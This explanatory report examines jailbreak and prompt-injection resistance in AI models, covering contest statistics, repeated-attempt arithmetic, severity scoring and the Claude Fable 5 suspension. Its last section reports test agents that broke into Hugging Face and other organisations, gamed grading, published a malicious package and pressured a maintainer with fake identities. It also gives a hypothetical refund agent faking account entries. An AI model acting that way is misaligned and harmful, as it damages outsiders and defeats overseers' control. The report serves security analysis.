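The improvement depends heavily on the subject and the developer. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaks for requests outside biological misuse take about 10 minutes. Some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The Trends Report attributes these differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. In an earlier public contest, AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097), so developers can't rely on greater capability to make their models more resistant.

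AISI's 2026 tests of newer models look similar. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed chatbot until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

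For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. Citing the system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced each reported attack, added a countermeasure and tested again. This is close to the conventional cycle of validation, repair and retesting, except that it has no clear end point, since AISI expected further testing to turn up similar attacks.

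OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI says it also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so it should notice if an old attack starts working again. These figures are self-reported and measure refusals on attacks OpenAI already had.

In July 2026 the testing non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its software combined known jailbreak techniques into several hundred thousand prompts, and it calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak this way, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 for every domain in the test, or $24 for cyber alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI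 found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

That estimate is for someone who uses FAR.AI's software without much skill. AISI's experts jailbroke GPT-5.6 within hours in some rounds, although they tested it before OpenAI had added all its countermeasures. At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's work would cost $1,200, far less than $14,000. FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Its figures are good evidence that two companies have made their models harder for amateurs to jailbreak, and that the other two could do much more with existing methods.

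### The prompt injection competition

The best data on indirect prompt injection come from a contest that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with AISI and several large developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

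In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. An attack succeeded only if the model took a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, concealed it from the user in its final answer. For example, an assistant sorting a mailbox might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed, information that real attackers often would not have.

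The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks even against the most resistant ones. These rates leave out cases where the model did the harmful thing but revealed the attack in its answer.

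Attacks often worked on more than one model. Participants submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But attacks transferred much less often from weak models to strong ones. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A contractor who practises on an open-weight model may therefore learn little about attacking a strong hosted one.

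Several models released since the contest do better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from a prompt injection benchmark. The benchmark also comes from Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of first attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

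Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a separate test of 129 browser scenarios. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives an upper bound, so attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Attackers who know more about Anthropic's safeguards may also find different methods. Results for earlier Opus models varied widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment but failed on 17.8% of single attempts in a graphical interface without extra safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. This does not necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 was less resistant to attacks in coding, since a stronger attack would produce the same pattern.

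Other benchmarks report much higher rates for some recent models. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's own agent software and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's. *INFUSE* (October 2026) reports an average of 19.6% across a range of models, many of them small or old. It also shows that a failed attack can do damage, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the refund assistant. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but the model completed 52.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% normally.

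### Repeated attempts

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With 600 attempts it is about 95%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, an attacker needs about 11 attempts for a chance of roughly 63%. Reducing *p* from 0.5% to 0.05% raises the number of attempts needed for that chance from 200 to 2,000. AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about a twentieth of a cent per query, so 2,000 queries would cost about a dollar, though a full agent task would cost more.

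Real attempts aren't independent, and published results differ from the formula's predictions. The table compares the two. Its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for later models come from VentureBeat and Schneier on Security.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
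| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 is much higher than the contest's 0.5% because this benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong, while the contest also counted participants' early drafts. The last two rows are less reliable because rounding has a large effect on such low rates.

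The measured rates are lower because a single average combines easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks never work in half of all scenarios and work 1% of the time in the other half. The average is 0.5%, but an attacker who made 200 attempts in each scenario would succeed in only about 43% of scenarios. Further attempts would soon achieve very little, because the attack can't work in most of the remaining scenarios.

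After the first success, the formula instead underestimates the attacker's chances. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, at least half worked again. An attacker might need 200 attempts to find wording that works, but his chance of success when he reuses it on another company's refund assistant is far better than 0.5%. He can also sell the wording or post it online.

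Defenders can also block an attacker after several failed attempts. A thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a bank card's four-digit PIN on each try. The PIN would not protect the card if he could keep guessing, but the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses. Similarly, if the billing company suspended a contractor's uploads after three suspicious invoices, an attack with a 0.5% success rate per attempt would have about a 1.5% chance of succeeding before the suspension. This only helps if the company notices the failures, and an invoice that fails to mislead the assistant may look like any other invoice.

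### Whether a higher cost to attackers counts as security

This evidence may show that developers are making models more secure in the ordinary sense. Hardly any security measure is perfect, and most work by making an attack take more effort than it is worth. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours of expert time would deter many people. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay dangerous uses, which gives governments and companies time to prepare before the same capabilities become cheap elsewhere.

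On the opposing view, any attack success rate above zero is a failure if attackers can repeat their attempts with little effort. Nasr and colleagues point out that some cryptographic defences can also be broken in principle, but only with more computing power than current technology can provide. They would not give the same credit to a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can beat in a day. Safeguards are also weakened because only the first attacker has to do all the work. A thousand people can copy an attack that took an expert seven hours to develop, with little effort of their own. FAR.AI found that the components of some working jailbreaks were already on public forums and in code repositories.

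The first reading is more convincing for a hosted model when the attacker needs many answers over several weeks. The developer can notice the attempts, close accounts and block a jailbreak after it leaks, so the attacker may have to find a new one several times. The second is more convincing for the contractor, who needs only one success and may never trigger an alarm. The billing company shouldn't rely on a falling attack success rate instead of limiting what the refund tool can do. For open-weight models, the first reading has little support, since an attacker can remove the refusals once and keep the altered copy.

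On the evidence so far, developers can fix particular jailbreaks but not the general weakness. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers should probably use the word "fixed" only for a specific attack and say which variations they have retested.

### What would settle it

Failed attacks cannot prove that a model is secure, however many there are. The clearest proof would be a design in which text marked as data cannot act as an instruction, with a guarantee that engineers could check as they check a parameterised query. The guarantee would have to cover the model itself, since designs such as CaMeL only constrain the software around it. Even that would not be enough to stop jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

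Short of a proof, a demanding public test could show that attacks had become too difficult for nearly everyone. The developer would give skilled attackers full details of its safeguards, offer a large prize and keep the contest open for months. It would publish every successful attack after fixing it. If successes became rarer over time and the published attacks did not help anyone find new ones, that would be strong evidence for the first reading. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate, but it lasted only three weeks and developers were not fixing their models during that time.

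Evaluators also have to measure effort the same way for each model. AISI's 7-hour figure from 2025 was for biological misuse and its 6-hour figure from 2026 was for cyber, so the two can't show whether progress has stalled. It would be better to have the same team try the same kinds of request on each new model and record how long it took to find the first universal jailbreak, and then the next one after the developer had responded. If those times grew to months, the effort would be beyond most criminals. If they stayed at a few hours after several more releases, developers would be repairing individual jailbreaks without making the next one much harder to find.

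## How the severity of a safeguard bypass can be judged

Two jailbreaks that each take an expert six hours to find can differ in severity, for example if one gets a chatbot to swear and the other gets it to help with a break-in. A developer with many reports has to decide which to work on first. A CVSS score gives the developer a starting point for ordinary software and for some AI flaws.

### How CVSS scored EchoLeak

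EchoLeak is a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on its user's emails and files. It let an outsider obtain information that Copilot could read. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025, and the CVE catalogue lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored it 9.3, or "critical", under CVSS 3.1 and published the vector, a line of abbreviations that records the assessor's eight choices:

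```
CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N
```

| Metric | Microsoft's choice | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no account on the victim's system | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | The victim does not have to click or approve anything | 0.85 |
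| Scope (S) | Changed | The damage extends beyond the component with the flaw | Changes the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | The attacker can read highly sensitive data | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | The attacker can alter some data, to limited effect | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | None | The system keeps running | 0 |

The top four metrics measure exploitability, or how easy the attack is. CVSS multiplies their weights together and by a constant:

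Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The bottom three measure impact, and CVSS combines them so that each further kind of loss adds less than it would alone:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

Because the scope is "changed", a special formula converts this figure into an impact score:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.72

The final score is 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72), which CVSS rounds up to 9.3.

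The score depends partly on judgement. If Microsoft had treated Copilot and the user's files as one system, the scope would have been "unchanged" and the score 8.2, which is "high" rather than "critical". But the assessors knew which product had the flaw and what data it could reach, so they had something specific to judge.

### The same metrics applied to a jailbreak

Suppose the tenant's poison prompt also works on the developer's own chat page, where the model has no tools, documents or access to other people's data.

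Under CVSS, the attack vector is clearly "network", and no other user has to do anything. Privileges are "none" or "low", depending on whether an account that anyone can open counts as a privilege. Complexity is harder to decide. It is "high" only when an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. If the prompt works on one attempt in five, the attacker can't control which attempt succeeds but can keep retrying until one does.

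No setting of the impact metrics fits this case well. The tenant has read nobody's secrets, the model's parameters are unchanged and the chat page still works. If the assessor therefore chooses "none" for all three metrics, the score is zero, because CVSS gives zero to any flaw without impact, however easy it is to exploit. Another assessor might count the forbidden answer as a loss of integrity, since the model did something its developer had trained it not to do. With "low" integrity impact and the easiest exploitability settings, the score is 5.3. With "high", it is 7.5, the same as for the missing login check. Whichever setting is chosen, a recipe for a nerve agent would get the same score as a rude poem, because none of the metrics takes the content of the answer into account.

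Version 4 of CVSS comes a little closer because it rates the vulnerable system separately from the systems that depend on it. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ3* groups the impact on the vulnerable system into three levels, the worst of which requires a high loss of both confidentiality and integrity. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* does the same for the dependent systems, and its worst level is for threats to human safety. The safety value describes a dependent system, such as a medical pump, that could injure someone if it fails. It doesn't fit the poison report, because a bare model has no dependent systems and the poisoner causes the injury.

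If the same model is given a refund tool, the metrics become usable again. A jailbreak could then alter the billing company's accounts by up to fifty pounds at a time, which an assessor could rate as a low loss of integrity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes the same point by comparing a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's production systems. The same jailbreak could work on both but cause a serious incident only in the second. The developer who receives the report often can't know which of these its customers have built, which is why the NCSC and AISI listed severity among their open questions in 2025.

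CVSS partly addresses this by letting customers adjust a supplier's score to suit their own systems. Based on experience with ordinary software, Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do this. It also reports that CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for US federal agencies. CISA now uses a decision tree based on factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a catalogued flaw within 30 days. It is trained on records of past attacks linked to CVE identifiers, and hardly any jailbreaks have such identifiers.

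### What a score for jailbreaks could measure

Developers and testers have mostly started by judging breadth, or how many questions a bypass works on. In a 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. FAR.AI sets a higher threshold, at more than three quarters of requests. A jailbreak that worked on 60% would be universal by Anthropic's test but not by FAR.AI's. Breadth is fairly easy to measure when everyone uses the same list of questions, but it misses a jailbreak that works on only one question, even if the answer could kill people.

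Gain is how far the model's answer takes someone beyond what was already available. If a user jailbreaks a model to learn about a poison but could have found the same information in a library book, the jailbreak gave them very little. Gain is probably the best single measure of harm, but judging it requires a specialist who knows what attackers can already do.

Severity also depends on how many people could use the method. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this diffusion and rates it on a scale from a method that only one sophisticated team can use to a prompt that anyone can copy from the internet. The effort needed to find a jailbreak is an imperfect guide, because it depends on who is looking. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks yielded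 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, while 500 attacks designed with expert guidance yielded 385.

Reliability matters most when the attacker loses something, such as an account, with each failure. It depends on how good the answers are as well as how often the model gives them. A prompt that always gets an answer is of little use if nine answers in ten are wrong and the attacker can't tell which ones. CNAS also considers depth, meaning whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long task by an agent.

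The last candidate is transfer to other models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score to a jailbreak that affects more models and more companies, which makes sense for a bounty programme that covers many developers. But transfer can conflict with gain. If ten models all give the same dangerous help, 0DIN would rate the jailbreak as more severe, while a developer that compares its model with the other nine could conclude that its failure gave the attacker nothing new.

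### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The lack of an agreed measure had serious consequences in June 2026, when the Amazon researchers' report led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. It also says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, a detail missing from Anthropic's account.

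How the report reached the government is less certain. Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)* says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and other officials. This is unconfirmed, as the wiki labels its account second-hand and drawn from the trade press. CNAS also mentions jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies but does not name them, and Anthropic's account refers only to Amazon.

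The two sides described the jailbreak's severity very differently. According to CNAS, the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", which is a reason to believe the report but is little evidence of how much harm the jailbreak could do. Anthropic at first described a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had seen only "verbal evidence". After its tests on weaker models, it called the jailbreak minor, and Katie Moussouris took a similar view. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged it minor at most, but acknowledged "very limited knowledge of the specifics".

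Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unusual abilities, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities and demonstration code in Amazon's report. The comparison is good evidence about those vulnerabilities but weaker evidence about the technique. To rule out a serious jailbreak, someone would also have to use the technique on harder targets that the weaker models could not handle.

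The definition of "universal" also caused trouble in this case. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's own documentation for the model, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The two statements can both be true if AISI's jailbreak covered too few kinds of request to count as universal, but they give very different impressions of how well the safeguards held.

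On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to one new filter for the reported technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the department withdrew its order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

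It is hard to see why the order was necessary if the old safeguards were that strong, and the government has not publicly explained why. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. He did not say how severe the jailbreak had been. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

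### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded with a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, including other widely available models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Breadth counts the different tasks or targets the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization measures how little skill and effort someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

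The total places the jailbreak on one of five levels, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

- **CJS-0, informational.** The jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and ignores the other axes. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, cites one of Anthropic's examples, a harmless SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials.
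- **CJS-1, low, and CJS-2, medium.** Most narrow jailbreaks would probably belong here, since Anthropic says that jailbreaks which unlock one specific harmful behaviour are typically of low to moderate severity.
- **CJS-3, high.** A technique that helped with many kinds of attack, but was still secret or hard to use, might fit here.
- **CJS-4, critical.** Anthropic's example is a publicly shared prompt that turns off the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

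The assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the model has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets a hosted model to write working attack code for three unrelated types of software flaw. Other public models fail at the same tasks, so capability gain is fairly high, although the score is reduced somewhat because an expert has to pick out the code that works. Breadth is also well above zero. Ease of weaponization is low because the technique works on only about one attempt in ten and requires some skill with language models. Discoverability is zero because the technique took her two months of specialist work to find and she has told only the developer. The report would probably rate about CJS-2.

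If someone then posts her wording online, discoverability reaches its maximum and the level probably rises, although the model is no weaker. If free models can write the same code a year later, capability gain falls to zero and the same jailbreak becomes CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

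A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it means one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity rating of another's failures. Grok 4.5, for example, was very cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. If a jailbroken Grok counts as a widely available tool, anything it can do no longer counts as a gain when somebody jailbreaks Claude. Adding the axes together also means a harmful jailbreak can get a lower rating because few people know about it. That is reasonable when the only person who knows the technique is a researcher waiting for a fix, but much less so when it is a foreign intelligence service.

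The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own, very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores nearly the same four components from zero to three. The top score for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that makes the model about as capable at cyber attacks as it would be without safeguards. For the top score in scope, a jailbreak must work in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but could not confirm that it helped develop the framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

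Both scales cover only cyber attacks, so neither can be used to score the tenant's poison report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. The axes would probably apply to biology too, but the baseline would be harder to establish, because an assessor can't safely test a pathogen the way they can run a scanner against software.

### Whether developers should grade their own flaws

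Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0. Anthropic did the testing and also led the work on the scale, which is a good reason to want someone else to check the result, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. They also say that one developer might care little about the category another considers most severe. FAR.AI has contacts at many of the companies, but finds that they still dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Anthropic's biology bounty is an extreme case, since Anthropic grades reports at its "sole criteria and discretion".

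Publishing a scale helps because outsiders can see which questions the developer has to answer. Anthropic's rule against lowering the calculated level adds little protection when the developer also supplies the four scores. For example, a developer can immediately end the assessment by scoring capability gain at zero.

People who report jailbreaks also have a stake in how severe the findings are judged to be. Bounty hunters earn more for a severe finding, and a competitor or a testing company may benefit from the publicity.

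The reply to the critics is that outsiders lack the evidence to grade a jailbreak properly. To measure gain, they may need the model without its safeguards. To measure reliability, they need to make thousands of attempts without losing their accounts. Only the developer can tell from its logs whether attackers are already using the technique. Techzine's verdict on Fable 5, for example, rested almost entirely on what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

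This is a strong argument for having developers run the tests, but it does little to justify giving them the final decision, because they control who sees the evidence. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Moussouris and let CAISI test its safeguards. AISI has worked with accounts exempt from bans. Outsiders can evidently get enough access when a developer is willing to give it.

Several bodies could check severity ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. CNAS would rather have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack, try variations, test them on other companies' models and rate the result. The two agencies could compare developers in a way no single company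 can, but a government that can take a model offline has its own reasons to defend a high rating. Resilient Cyber suggests OWASP, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System has reached version 0.8. The project's founding members include Resilient Cyber's author and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so it would not be fully independent of the developers.

The checkers would need to repeat only part of the assessment. An outside expert who has the prompt and a shared list of requests can test breadth, and anyone can search public forums to see whether the technique is already there. Capability gain relies most on what the developer reports and can reduce the whole score to zero, so an independent grader should check that comparison first, using harder tasks than those in the original report.

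## What to do when a model causes harm without an attacker

A severity score mostly measures what access an attacker needs, how much the flaw helps him, and how easily he could learn the technique. But a model can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose the billing company tells its refund assistant to clear a backlog of complaints by the end of the month. The refund tool issues a refund only when the accounts show two payments for the same job, and many of the complaints are about something else. If the assistant also has permission to correct the accounts, it might add a second payment to each tenant's record, issue the refunds and close the complaints. No tenant has lied, no contractor has planted a line in an invoice, and the refund tool has worked as its programmers intended.

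An engineer should remove the assistant's permission to edit the accounts, which is an ordinary repair. But the assistant would still have a goal it can't reach legitimately, and it might find another way to reach it. Vulnerability management covers the mistake in the permissions but has no step for an agent that looks for such mistakes.

### The 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had targeted real systems or people they had not been told to attack. All three cases happened during cyber evaluations, which use hacking exercises to measure an agent's abilities. The testers had turned off some of the safeguards that customers get, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do.

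| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Intrusion into Hugging Face, with loss of code and credentials | Intrusion into three organisations, with loss of credentials and data | None found |
| Missing controls | The safeguards customers get, and monitoring of the agents' reasoning | A check that the internet was off, and live monitoring | Limits on internet access, and live monitoring |
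| How the case came to light | Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Anthropic searched its old test records after OpenAI's announcement | A security alert about data leaving a test machine |

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 production server workers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

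The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

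OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

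Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July.

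Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a search of 141,006 of the company's own evaluation runs. In six of them, the earliest dating from April, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In the worst case, the model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

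The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed it, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful pattern but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish one. It also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. That description fits a model that had false information about its surroundings, but it is harder to apply to Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its targets were real.

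The third case was less damaging but involved more deception. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agents didn't have to escape containment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

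Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The rate for Mythos 5 is about one run in five, but its runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, an error in the task also made it look impossible to solve within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed.

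None of this shows how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions in the same test could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging, but OpenAI measured it on only one test and after the event. There are also other cases besides these three. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Meta and Google have each disclosed an escape from a test environment.

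### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It sorts the risks of AI agents into five categories.

- **Privilege.** The agent has more access than its task requires, like a refund assistant that can edit the accounts. Organisations often review permissions only when they first deploy an agent, while other systems gradually come to rely on it.
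- **Design and configuration.** The set-up is insecure. For example, the software may check an agent's permissions once at the start and not before each action. Anthropic's open internet connection would belong here.
- **Behaviour.** The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, because installing them means restarting. Agents may also mislead people, or act differently while under evaluation.
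- **Structure.** Agents and tools depend on one another, so one agent's mistake becomes another's input and the error spreads.
- **Accountability.** When several agents each handle part of a payment, it may be impossible to tell which decision caused a wrong one.

These categories allow for accidents, but a malicious person starts the incident in three of the five scenarios in the agencies' guidance, which gives one scenario for each category. In the behaviour scenario, for example, a malicious insider gets an agent to delete firewall logs.

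The agencies mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad access, and assume that they may behave unexpectedly. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs. Under this advice, small capped refunds might be acceptable because the company can afford the occasional mistake, but it would keep the assistant away from the accounts that the refund check relies on.

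The guidance recommends a method from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its users start with the losses they want to avoid and ask how each action the system can take might lead to one. For the refund tool, they would consider a refund that isn't owed, one that is owed but never arrives, one issued before the accounts check, and one issued twice. They would then turn each possibility into a rule for the system to enforce. STPA can be used to find a false refund that nobody intended, whereas STRIDE had no obvious row for accidental harm. STPA may be the most useful idea in the guidance for this problem, although a small company would need time and some training to apply it.

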